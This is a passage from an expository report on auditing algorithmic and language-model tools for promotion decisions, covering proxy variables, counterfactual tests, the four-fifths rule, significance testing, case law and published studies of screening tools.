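With two ordinary fields, the model gives everyone in the last set almost exactly group B's rate, including the three members of group A. A real file has hundreds of fields, and a model can combine them in ways that a board member with two minutes per file can't.

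Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*, compare this with redlining, in which American mortgage lenders rejected applications by ZIP code and so rejected Black applicants without mentioning race. They also describe a way to train a model with group membership included, so that the other fields predict only through their own direct effects. An agency can use this method to test for proxies. In the example, adding the group field to an analyst's copy of the model would reduce the weight on the Harbor office to zero, showing that the office was only a proxy for the group. The test needs accurate data on group membership, and it finds proxies only for groups the agency has recorded.

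The armed forces have tried removing demographic information from the files that human promotion boards read. Eliezer, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Removing Demographic Indicators from Military Selection Boards*, studied the Air Force's removal of a minority designator in 2002 and the Navy's and Army's removal of photographs. After controlling for rank, year and existing trends, they found that none of these changes had a significant effect on minority officers' promotion rates. But Federal Times reported a RAND finding, which RAND called preliminary, that more minority officers won promotion in the few years after the services removed photographs. Eliezer and colleagues finished their research about two years after the Army's change, so they had little Army data from after the change, and the effect there is still uncertain.

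Both studies concern people reading files, so they don't show what deletion does to a model. But the first also lists clues that remained in the files. Names and pronouns appeared throughout the evaluations and awards. Other clues were colleges, home addresses, volunteer work and, in the Army and Marine Corps, height and weight. Some career fields had once been closed to women, so a long record in one of them indicated that the person was a man. The services could delete some of this at great expense, but they can't delete career history, because boards need it to judge candidates.

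### The military intelligence error

In the best-known military example, the Army's command screening algorithm wrongly left out more than 30 military intelligence officers one year. The error had nothing to do with race or sex, and nobody had deleted the wrong field. According to Task & Purpose, Maj. Gen. Rampy blamed the wording of evaluations in certain branches, and staff had to invite the officers by hand.

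Rampy did not explain which words caused the problem. The algorithm had probably learned which phrases signal high praise mainly from other branches, where senior raters write about leading troops. A rater in military intelligence may praise an officer's analysis just as highly. If the algorithm had seldom seen such phrases next to top scores, it would have scored them as average.

The Army's newer tool for sergeants' boards ignores soldiers' names, branches and ranks, which is why officials called it "naive," MeriTalk reported. Malejko, who built the officer model, said some of those attributes might correlate with different scores. Ignoring names is easy and sensible, as long as the software also removes names and pronouns from the text of each evaluation.

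The Army left branch out of the officer model's training data in 2023, but this did not prevent the military intelligence error because the wording still indicated an officer's branch. Leaving branch out can even make such errors harder to fix, since a model without that field can't learn that the same phrase is strong praise in one branch and routine in another. The Army could instead rank officers within their own branch, or compare each branch's pass rate on the screen from year to year and investigate any sudden fall. Both require the branch field, but only outside the scoring model.

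The error was also unusually easy to catch, because a whole branch was missing from the list. If the wording had only lowered every intelligence officer's score by a tenth of a point, the Army would have lost a few borderline candidates and probably never noticed. The sergeants' tool has many more chances for such an error, because enlisted soldiers work in well over a hundred specialties, some of them tiny.

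### Comparing the score with other measures

An agency can look for proxies before they cause an incident, starting with the comparisons that construct validity calls for. A leadership score should correlate with other measures of leadership and have little to do with the length of the supervisor's paragraphs. In *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021) argue that employers need evidence that a tool measures something relevant to the job, whatever technology it uses, and that many AI selection tools, perhaps most, come with too little documentation for employers to tell whether they do.

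The agency can also check how much of the variation in scores depends on who the supervisor is. If 40 supervisors each have ten of the 400 candidates, chance alone would make supervisors account for about 10 percent of the variation. A figure of 35 percent would be a warning. Some supervisors have better staff, so the agency should also look at employees who changed supervisors while doing the same job. If these employees' scores jumped but their error rates stayed the same, the scores probably reflect the supervisor rather than the employee's work.

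Research on Marine Corps officer evaluations shows how ambiguous these comparisons can be. CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy and Marine Corps, reported that marks rose with class standing and prior military experience, which it found encouraging. The marks also differed systematically between occupations and between Black and white officers, which it called a potential cause for concern. Correlations like these can't show whether the differences came from the raters or the officers, but they can help an agency decide what to investigate next.

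### Removing inputs

A developer can retrain the model without a given field and measure how much accuracy it loses on held-out people. The loss depends on what the model is trying to predict, so the agency can compare it across outcomes. Suppose that dropping "time in the director's office" cuts the model's correlation with the board's ranking from 0.80 to 0.70 but leaves its correlation with later performance ratings at 0.20. The field helped the model predict the board's ranking but did not improve its prediction of later performance. With 74 ratings, the agency couldn't detect a small change in the second correlation, so it would need to pool several rounds before relying on this result.

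Removing one field at a time can also make every field look harmless. If office, supervisor and home address all carry the same information, the model loses almost nothing when any one of them is removed, because the other two replace it. Hyde and colleagues found this kind of overlap on a large scale in Air Force records, where they could predict career outcomes from administrative data alone or from the text of performance reports alone. So the agency should remove related fields together.

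A related method estimates how much each field changes each person's prediction. Gelder and colleagues describe using it on Navy officers with at least ten years' service to find out what predicted promotion to commander. An officer's subspecialty was a strong predictor in every demographic group, but the subspecialties that predicted promotion differed from group to group. The model's results don't explain why, so the Navy would have to find out whether the subspecialties prepared people differently for the job, or whether boards valued the same subspecialty differently depending on who held it.

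### Changing irrelevant details

In another test, the analyst keeps the model the same, changes one detail in a file that should not matter, then scores the file again and checks whether the result changes. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, built an audit on this idea and tried it on his own model. The model used census records, including sex, race and whether the person was over 40, to predict who earned more than $50,000, a stand-in for passing a hiring screen. The audit changed the protected details to those of the favored group and scored each of 14,653 people again.

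About 8 percent of the decisions changed. Just under 1 percent were rejections that would have been acceptances, and reviewing the 5 percent of cases with the largest shifts found 55 percent of them. Selecting cases for review by group membership found 6 percent. Barach also tested a more obvious measure, the share of a person's score that came from protected details. It did worse than chance at finding changed decisions because it ignored how close each person was to the cut-off, where a small shift can change the decision.

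When Barach reversed every flagged decision, women's selection rate rose from 8 percent of men's to only 45 percent, because education and working hours also differed between men and women. If developers have already deleted sex and race from a promotion tool's inputs, switching them changes nothing, and the audit shows zero bias however many proxies remain. An agency therefore has to test its model by changing the inputs the model uses.

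For the caseworker, this means her supervisor's prose. The agency could have an editor rewrite 50 evaluations in more fluent language with the same facts, and score both versions. It should first score the originals twice, because some language models give the same text different scores on different runs. Suppose fluency adds 0.05 on average, which is only a quarter of the standard deviation of the agency's scores (0.20). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 30 of the 400 candidates are within 0.05 below the cut-off, and any one of them could have made the list if their supervisor had written more fluently.

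Changing a detail in a file can show that the model responds to it, but not whether the detail helps predict performance. This test also covers only the details somebody thought to change.

### Changing relevant qualifications

A tool that gave everyone the same score would pass every test of irrelevant changes, so the agency also has to check that relevant changes move the score. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on nine language models. Two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote résumés to fit 186 real job descriptions. Each basic résumé met exactly the required qualifications. The researchers then made better and worse versions by adding or removing one, two or three qualifications, and equal versions that differed only in wording and in signs of race and gender. Each of the nine models could pick a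 candidate or decline to choose.

| Model | Picked the better résumé, one qualification apart | Picked the better résumé, three apart | Declined to choose between equals, software engineering jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

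The ranges cover résumés written by the two different models. Llama 3.3 looks neutral between equally qualified candidates, but it also often declined to choose when one candidate was plainly better. Llama 3.1 nearly always picked someone. In some cases the models rated two candidates as equally qualified and then chose one for "better formatting" that did not exist. Larger and newer models did better, so a current model would probably do better than all of these.

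The models also favored other groups over white men. When choosing between equal candidates with explicit signs of race and gender, such as an award from a professional association, they wrongly picked white men 14 percent of the time and the other groups 24 percent on average. GPT-5 showed almost no difference when it had to choose.

Castleman and colleagues call the first result criterion validity, but no candidate in the study ever did a job, so the term means something weaker here than a correlation with performance. The study tests whether a model can read a list of qualifications. Scores fell by an average of 9 points on real anonymized résumés, and the researchers regard good results as necessary but not sufficient. The evidence also comes from hiring, so a promotion tool would need the same test on the agency's own files, for instance by removing the only record that a candidate had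 trained new staff.

### Asking people who know the job

The last check is to show the model's most important features to experienced team leaders and ask how each relates to the work. Their answers are unreliable if they see the weights first, because people can think of a reason why almost any feature would matter. The agency could mix the ten strongest features with ten that the model ignores, and ask the team leaders to match each one to a duty in the job analysis or say that it matches none.

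The review requires features that people can read. A language model that turns a paragraph into hundreds of numbers doesn't provide them, but RAND's key-term models, built from Air Force performance reports, produced phrases that expert raters recognized. RAND also proposed summary reports highlighting the statements that most helped or hurt a person's record. A candidate or board member could dispute those statements.

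Raters' recognition of a feature is only weak support for using it, though. Experienced raters learned from their own promotions which phrases boards reward, so they may approve a convention that has little to do with performance. The review also has to be repeated for each grade, because Hyde and colleagues found that some features were always associated with promotion while others gained or lost importance with seniority.

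### When a proxy is also relevant

Castleman's and Barach's methods both classify every detail about a person as relevant or irrelevant, but command experience belongs in both categories. In an army that once closed combat jobs to women, a record of infantry command identifies an officer as a man. It also shows that the officer has made decisions for a hundred people under pressure, which is much of what a battalion commander does on a larger scale.

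The agency faces a smaller version of this with acting service, when a caseworker fills in for an absent team leader. Say that 90 of the 300 candidates in group A have done it, and 15 of the 100 in group B. A model that rewards acting service will favor group A. To defend the input, the agency should first link it to particular duties, such as allocating cases. Then it should check whether, within each group, people with acting service get better ratings after promotion. If they don't, the input was only a proxy for group membership. Group B gets only 14 promotions a round, so the check needs data from several rounds.

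Even an advantage that holds in both groups could have three explanations. Acting service may teach people to lead, or supervisors may offer it to people who already lead well. In either case, it would be a useful predictor. But supervisors may also offer it to friends and later rate them generously, which would not make it useful. The agency can rule out this third explanation by using raters who had no part in choosing who served in acting roles.

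The agency should also use the narrowest version of the experience that still predicts performance. "Led five or more people for three months" is easier to defend than "served in a prestigious office", and more people will have had the chance to do it. If the input passes these checks, the agency can reasonably keep it and examine who gets offered acting service. Board members and personnel staff told Eliezer and colleagues they thought disparities in the armed forces often began with unequal access to key assignments, well before a board met.

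### Language models that read evaluations

A language model given a whole evaluation can respond to anything in it, including details nobody listed as an input. Public tests on real promotion text, such as RAND's, have mostly measured the models' agreement with promotion boards, so the evidence on what else they respond to comes from related tasks.

The closest study, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), tested models that rate contact-center workers from their calls. It varied 13 kinds of detail about a worker's identity, context and style, and counted how often a yes-or-no judgment reversed. Mentioning the worker's past performance reversed the most judgments, up to 16.4 percent. Larger models were fairer, but fairness was not related to accuracy, so an agency can't infer one from the other.

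Promotion decisions should take past performance into account, unlike a review of how someone handled a single call. But a model that reads ten years of reports in order may count one supervisor's early rating repeatedly, by letting that rating influence how it reads each later report. The agency can check for this by having the model score each report separately, with the other years hidden, and comparing the total with the model's score for the whole file.

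Style can also act as a proxy. *Invisible Filters* (2025) had language models score job interview transcripts from India and the United Kingdom after replacing names and places with placeholders. The Indian transcripts still scored lower on all four measures, including hireability. The candidates were different people, so some of the gap could reflect their answers, but the result fits a preference for Western ways of talking. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists other features that can inflate a language model's scores, such as length, a warm tone and the names of authorities. A supervisor's comments could include all three.

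An agency might avoid relying on the supervisor's writing by having the model read what candidates write about themselves. Campion, Campion and colleagues did this with 1,828 applications to the US Air Force's Officer Training School, using the applicants' text to predict who was selected. Their evidence concerns hiring rather than promotion. The approach also replaces the influence of the supervisor's writing skill with that of the candidate's writing skill, which is relevant to some jobs but not others.

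Supervisors can now also have AI write the evaluation. In 2023 the State Department forbade its employees to do this, citing security and privacy. Blaser argued that the department should allow it because the software would help the subordinates of bad writers. She may be right when people read the evaluations, but when a language model scores them, the benefit may go to whoever used a language model to write. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. The model that judged the feedback gave lower scores than human raters did to the assistants' feedback and higher scores to the AI feedback. Castleman and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were not necessarily better at judging résumés they had written themselves, so the effect may depend on the task.

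The agency can test this by taking 50 evaluations that supervisors wrote without AI, having a language model rewrite each one from the same facts, and scoring both versions with the promotion tool. It should repeat the test with a second language model, in case the tool gives higher scores to text from its own model. Until the results are in, it should ask supervisors to record whether they used AI, because a tool trained on the phrases in old evaluations may misread new ones, just as the Army's algorithm apparently misread military intelligence evaluations.

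## Comparing selection rates between groups

Comparing how often the tool selects members of each group can reveal a disparity whatever its cause, while a search for proxies finds only the ones someone thought to look for. The comparison needs no performance ratings, so the agency can do it on the day it gets the scores. The analyst decides who was in the pool and what counts as being selected, calculates each group's selection rate, divides the lower rate by the higher, and tests whether chance could explain the gap.

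### Who was in the pool

The invented agency's tool scored all 400 eligible employees, so they are all in its pool. Many employers instead announce a vacancy and consider only those who apply. Suppose the agency had done that, and 240 of the 300 people in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B had applied. If the tool had recommended the same 74 people, the selection rates would be 25 percent (60 of 240) for group A and 23.3 percent (14 of 60) for group B. The impact ratio would be 0.93, compared with 0.70 when the pool is everyone eligible.

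The ratio among applicants describes how the tool treated the people who applied. The ratio among everyone eligible also reflects whatever kept 40 members of group B from applying. The agency would want to know if their supervisors had discouraged them. Under the Uniform Guidelines, in the text published by the EEOC (2024), a gap too small to break the four-fifths rule could still be adverse impact if the employer had disproportionately discouraged one group's applicants. A larger gap might not be adverse impact if special recruiting had brought in an unusual mix of candidates. The agency should calculate both ratios, but choose its main one before the round so that it can't pick whichever looks better afterwards.

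The US government has just made its own promotion pools harder to define. Since the early 1950s, employees in competitive jobs at grade 5 and above on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, have generally had to serve 52 weeks in a grade before promotion to the next. In May 2026, OPM proposed abolishing this time-in-grade rule, partly because it could keep qualified people out of the pool. The final rule came out on October 19, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

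Suppose the invented agency's pool now also includes 100 employees with less than a year in grade, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. The tool recommends none of them because their files contain little information. It recommends the same 74 people as before, but the selection rates are now 16.7 percent for group A (60 of 360) and 10 percent for group B (14 of 140), and the impact ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.60. An analyst who compared the two years without noticing that the rule for inclusion in the pool had changed would think the tool had become worse for group B.

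Candidates must still meet the qualification standards, which often require a year of experience at the level of the next lower grade, but that experience can come from any paid or unpaid work. A personnel officer who used to check a date in a record now has to judge whether a candidate's experience counts. That judgment is a selection procedure, and the agency should compare how often each group passes it. OPM also lets agencies keep their own waiting period, so two agencies' ratios may describe quite different pools. Drawing on experience as a federal personnel chief, Tarquinii (2026) argued in *OPM is ending a promotion rule* that managers need to pay closer attention to who gets the assignments that make employees competitive. An agency can also compare selection rates for those assignments, including acting service.

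### What counts as selection

Selection by the tool means being one of the 74 names it sends to the board, while selection by the whole process means getting the job. For a succession list, selection could mean a place on the list or on the command course that follows. If the software only ranks people and the board reads down the ranking until it has enough names, selection means ranking above the point where the board stopped.

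The four-fifths rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate among the groups, so a majority group can have the low ratio. With five or six groups, the highest rate may belong to a very small one. If the system recommends two of the agency's four Pacific Islander candidates, that group's rate is 50 percent and every other group fails the rule when compared with it. An analyst should set a minimum group size in advance.

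### From the ratio to a test of chance

The tool recommended 60 of 300 people in group A, or 20 percent, and 14 of 100 in group B, or 14 percent. Dividing 14 by 20 gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact.

The usual test of whether chance could explain the gap is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. Here p is 74/400, or 0.185, and the bottom of the fraction comes to 0.0448. Dividing the gap of 0.06 by that gives a z of about 1.34. By convention a gap is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty. A z of 1.34 or more, in either direction, happens about 18 percent of the time. The gap is not significant.

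The tool gives the same file the same score every time, so "chance" here refers to who happened to be in the pool that year. The test calculates how often a gap this large would appear if group had nothing to do with who got a high score. A large gap is real in any case, since these 14 people got recommendations and the other 86 did not, but it is uncertain whether the tool would produce a similar gap among the next 400 people.

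One round gives only a rough estimate of the agency's impact ratio. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.20, so the tool may select group B at less than half of group A's rate or at a higher rate than group A. If two of the 74 recommendations had gone to group B instead of group A, the selection rates would be 19.3 percent for group A and 16 percent for group B. The ratio would rise to 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the z statistic would still be too small to be statistically significant.

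The z-test uses an approximation that is unreliable when the counts are small. Fisher's exact test instead calculates the probability directly from the number of possible outcomes. If 74 names are drawn at random from 400, of which 100 are from group B, the draw contains 14 or fewer names from group B about 11.6 percent of the time. Adding the results at least as unlikely in the other direction gives 23 percent, against 18 percent from the z-test, so neither test finds a significant difference at the 5 percent level. In a small office, the two tests can disagree. If an office has ten candidates from group A and six from group B, and all five promotions go to group A, z is 2.09, which is significant at the 5 percent level, but the exact test gives a probability of about 9 percent.

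The four-fifths rule often gives a false alarm when names are drawn at random from the same hat. Group B's selection rate falls below 80 percent of group A's in about 19 percent of draws, and group A's falls below 80 percent of group B's in another 19 percent, so more than a third of these neutral draws fail the rule. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, also found in several simulations that the rule often signaled adverse impact where the groups did not differ.

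Succession lists are the extreme case because they select so few people. If the agency picks five future regional heads from its 400 employees, 300 in group A and 100 in group B, a list with one person from group B gives that group a selection rate 0.75 times group A's. A list with two people from group B gives group A a selection rate 0.50 times group B's. No list of five can pass the four-fifths rule for both groups.

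### Small agencies and large services

A service 100 times larger has 30,000 candidates in group A and 10,000 in group B. Its tool recommends 20 percent of group A and 17 percent of group B. The impact ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z is about 6.6, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. If the tool had recommended group B at group A's rate, it would have recommended 300 more people from group B.

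| | Invented agency | Service 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, group A | 60 of 300 (20%) | 6,000 of 30,000 (20%) |
| Recommended, group B | 14 of 100 (14%) | 1,700 of 10,000 (17%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.41 to 1.20 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| z | 1.34 | 6.6 |
| Group B recommendations short of group A's rate | 6 | 300 |

A small agency can therefore fail the rule by chance, and a large service can pass it despite a real and harmful gap. A significance test alone can miss a large gap in the small agency and flag a modest one in the large service. The agency's gap would be significant only if group B received 11 or fewer of the 74 recommendations, a ratio of 0.52 or lower. If the tool on average recommends 20 percent of group A and 14 percent of group B, a single round has only about a one in four chance of producing a significant result. In the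 large service, rates of 20 and 19 percent would be significantly different, although their ratio is 0.95.

The Guidelines partly addressed both problems. They allowed that a gap might not be adverse impact if it was based on small numbers and was not statistically significant, and that a smaller gap could be adverse impact if it was significant "in both statistical and practical terms". They did not define practical significance. An agency can deal with this by reporting the ratio, its interval and the number of people in the shortfall together, so that readers can judge the size of the gap for themselves.

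### Pooling several years

When one round was too small to be reliable, the Guidelines also allowed evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere. If the hypothetical agency's tool recommended 20 percent of one group and 14 percent of the other for three years in a row, the combined data would give a z of 2.3, and the gap would be statistically significant. The agency would need about five rounds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size.

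Adding raw counts across years can mislead, though. Suppose that in one year the agency promotes 20 percent of each group, from 300 candidates in group A and 100 in group B. The next year it absorbs another office, has 300 candidates in each group, and promotes only 5 percent of each. The two groups had identical rates in both years. Yet the combined counts are 75 of 600 for group A (12.5 percent) and 35 of 400 for group B (8.75 percent), an impact ratio of 0.70, because a larger share of group B's candidates were considered in the year with the lower promotion rate.

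The remedy is to calculate, for each year separately, how many selections group B would have received if group made no difference, and then add up the shortfalls. In this example the shortfall is zero in both years. For the three rounds of 74 recommendations, it is 4.5 a year, or 13.5 in total. The formal version is the Mantel–Haenszel test, which works equally well for combining districts or specialties.

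Pooling three promotion rounds also yields less than three rounds' worth of independent evidence, because an employee whom the tool passes over one year is usually a candidate again the next, with much the same file. The agency could count each person once over the whole period. It should also start a new count whenever it retrains the model, because the pooled average may otherwise hide a version that did far worse than the others.

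### Where the cut-off falls

On a ranked list, the impact ratio depends on how far down the agency selects. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an average 0.24 standard deviations lower in group B is enough to produce the agency's selection rates of 20 and 14 percent. Under the same assumptions, these are the ratios at other cut-offs.

| Names on the list | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z |
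|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | 3.0% | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| 36 | 10% | 6.4% | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| 74 | 20% | 14% | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 191 | 50% | 40.6% | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| 313 | 80% | 72.7% | 0.91 | 1.5 |

The tool and the candidates are the same in every row. An agency that wanted to pass the four-fifths rule could send the board 191 names instead of 74. That might be a good idea anyway, since the board would see more people. But if the members work down the list from the top and stop at 74, only the reported number changes. The Guidelines recognized that how an employer uses a score matters too. Evidence that justifies using a procedure as a pass/fail screen might not be enough to justify ranking people by it.

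The four-fifths rule is particularly weak for filters that nearly everyone passes. For example, software that checks whether candidates have the right course certificates might pass 98 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. The impact ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the rule. But the software rejects one in five members of group B and only one in fifty members of group A. With 300 candidates in group A and 100 in group B, the z statistic for the difference is 6.3. For filters like this, the agency should also compare rejection rates.

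### Testing each stage

A promotion process usually has several stages, and a balanced final result can hide an imbalance at one of them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on this situation in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut's welfare department had provisionally promoted four Black employees to supervisor, and they had done the job for almost two years. To keep it, they had to pass a written test. The state gave the test to 329 candidates in December 1978, and all four employees failed.

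About 54 percent of the 48 Black candidates passed the test, compared with about 80 percent of the 259 white candidates, giving an impact ratio of 0.68 and a z of about 3.8. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Black candidates scored 6.7 points lower on average than white candidates, and the state had apparently set the pass mark at 65, below the overall average of 70.4, to reduce the disparity.

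The four sued. Shortly before the trial, the state promoted candidates who had passed the test, choosing them by past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It also used what an appeals court called an affirmative action program, though the state disputed that description. It promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white ones, or 22.9 percent of the Black candidates who had taken the test and 13.5 percent of the white ones. The state argued that this "bottom line" answered any complaint about the test.

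The Court rejected the argument five to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, protects individuals, and that promoting other Black employees was no remedy for someone barred by a test that might have nothing to do with the job. The state had to show that the test measured skills a welfare supervisor needs, though the Court did not hold the test invalid. In dissent, Justice Powell objected that the employees had used group statistics to prove their case and then denied the employer the use of them in reply.

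Powell had a point about consistency. But whichever side was right about the law, an agency needs the figures for each stage to know what its software does. In Connecticut, for example, the final figures mixed the effects of the test and of what the state did afterwards. The white candidates' final promotion rate was only 0.59 of the Black candidates' rate, so the process as a whole failed the four-fifths rule against white candidates, though with 46 promotions the gap was not statistically significant.

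The invented agency could end up in the same position. Suppose it has only 40 posts, the tool sends the board 60 names from group A and 14 from group B, and the board promotes 30 and 10 of them. Each group's final promotion rate is 10 percent. The tool still selected group B at 0.70 of group A's rate, and the board made up the difference by promoting a larger share of the group B names it saw. The board never saw the name of a group B caseworker whom the tool left out because of how her supervisor wrote.

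A selection process can also fail the four-fifths rule overall even when each stage passes it. If group B passes an eligibility filter at 0.90 of group A's rate, the tool's screen at 0.85 and the board at 0.90, the overall ratio is 0.69. The agency should report every stage alongside the overall result. The enforcement agencies behind the Guidelines had usually relied on the overall result, but they said in 1978 that this policy governed which cases they pursued and did not settle the legal question.

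### One vendor's tool across 156 employers

The largest published test of a commercial screening tool comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thinking. For each job, the company trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the models recommended 58 percent of a position's applicants.

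Across the whole data set, the recommendation rates were 58.3 percent for white applicants, 56.8 for Hispanic, 53.3 for Asian and 52.5 for Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, and the company's researchers had earlier reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6 percent) showed adverse impact against them, compared with 17 of 877 positions for white applicants.

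Because they were testing hundreds of positions, the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms at 5 percent. After the correction, 10.6 percent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3 percent against Asian applicants. More than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to the affected positions. If the models for those positions had matched the recommendation rate of the most favored group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have passed.

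The averages hid this because models that did not disfavor a group offset those that did in other jobs. Even grouping by occupation was too coarse. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 15 of 48 positions had adverse impact before the correction. A public service would make the same mistake if it reported a single ratio for a whole army. The Army's algorithm once left out more than 30 military intelligence officers. If a similar error occurred in a specialty with many members of one group, the service-wide figure might not show it. Testing by specialty and grade brings back the problem of small numbers, so a service needs both the pooled figure and the breakdown.

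The study has limits as evidence about hiring and more as evidence about promotion. About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, so the results would be skewed in either direction if those who did differed from the rest. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact, partly because they had to exclude positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. They did not measure applicants' quality or how well the models predicted performance, so they can't say whether a given gap was justified or whether another model would have worked as well with a smaller gap. They also don't know what employers did with the recommendations, although they think applicants the models rejected rarely reached a human reviewer. The study is further removed from promotion because it used games, which provide a different kind of evidence from a personnel file.

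An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 percent of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten, a higher share than if each decision were independent. This was partly because the company reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. A public service has only one employer and usually one tool, which reads much the same file every year, so an employee it misjudges once is likely to be misjudged again. The agency can check for this by counting the people the tool has passed over in every round and having the board read a sample of their files without the scores.

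### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, makes this kind of comparison public. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must have an independent auditor calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to show that the tool predicts performance.

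If a tool gives scores without a pass mark, the city's rules have the auditor count everyone above the median as selected. With the invented agency's scores, that would give a ratio of about 0.82, high enough to reassure a reader, but the agency actually takes the top 74, which gives 0.70. The city also lets an auditor use data a vendor has gathered from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example calculation appears to merge all of that data, which is the kind of averaging that hid the gaps in the pymetrics records.

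Compliance has been weak. Research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so when an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't apply. An employer with a poor ratio has an incentive to decide that it doesn't. Published ratios are therefore likely to be better than those of employers that published nothing, which makes them a poor benchmark for an agency's own tool.

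### A rule of thumb or a definition of fairness

Computer scientists who work on fair algorithms have often defined a fair outcome by a ratio of 0.80 and built it into training as a constraint. Critics say this misreads the four-fifths rule. Under the Guidelines, enforcement agencies "generally" regarded a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, with exceptions in both directions, and an employer could still justify the procedure by validating it. The training constraint leaves out the exceptions, the test of whether the difference could be due to chance, and whether the procedure predicts performance.

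Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it, and outside researchers confirmed that it had constrained the seven models they inspected in this way during training. But real applicants differed from the people in the training data, and in the pymetrics records, about a tenth of the positions with enough data on Black applicants still had adverse impact against them.

Meeting the threshold also does not show that the tool works. A lottery would give every group an impact ratio close to 1 over enough rounds. Under the Guidelines as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an employer did not have to validate a procedure that had no adverse impact. The agencies still encouraged all employers to use valid procedures, especially employers operating under merit principles, as most public services do.

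The rule is defensible as a screening device. A personnel officer can apply it with a pocket calculator, and a regulator can apply it to thousands of employers whose data it will never analyze in detail. It also gives some indication of the size of a gap, which a significance test does not. The EEOC found the existing approach useful enough to issue guidance on it for software. Its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the adverse impact requirements might apply to selection tools that use AI. OPM has since called the Guidelines unlawful and removed references to them from its hiring regulation, but the arithmetic is still as useful to an agency checking its own tool.

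The harm from the rule's false alarms depends on how the agency responds to them. If the invented agency responds to a ratio of 0.70 by pooling its past rounds, looking for proxies and checking the scores against later performance, a false alarm takes some analysts' time. If it instead adjusts the list until the ratio passes, it only needs to replace two names from group A with two from group B. That would change four people's careers and raise legal questions, and the agency would still not know why its tool scored group B lower.

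## Reducing group differences without losing validity

Suppose the invented agency pools its past rounds instead of adjusting the list. After five rounds, its tool predicts performance as a team leader with a corrected correlation of 0.36, but the impact ratio is still 0.70, a gap too persistent to attribute to chance. The agency wants to close the gap without making the tool less accurate. If the tool scores group B lower than its members' later work justifies, correcting that error serves both aims. If the tool predicts equally well for both groups, closing the gap may make its predictions somewhat less accurate.

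### Testing for differential prediction

Differential prediction is a difference between groups in the performance that the same score predicts. The standard test, which T. A. Cleary published in 1968 in a study of college grades, fits a single regression to everyone who has a score and a rating:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

Here "group" is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The analyst first subtracts the average score from every score, because otherwise b₂ would describe people who scored zero, and there are none. If the average score among team leaders is 0.70, the result might be

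rating = 3.4 + 1.0 × (score − 0.70) + 0.2 × group − 0.5 × (score − 0.70) × group

A team leader in group A with an average score has a predicted rating of 3.4. The coefficient of 1.0 means that in group A, each extra tenth of a point in the score predicts an extra tenth of a point in the rating. The 0.2 is an intercept difference, so a group B leader with the same average score has a predicted rating of 3.6. The −0.5 is a slope difference. In group B, each extra tenth in the score predicts only 0.05 more in the rating, so a high score is a weaker sign of good leadership there. At a score of 0.90, the predicted ratings are 3.6 for group A and 3.7 for group B.

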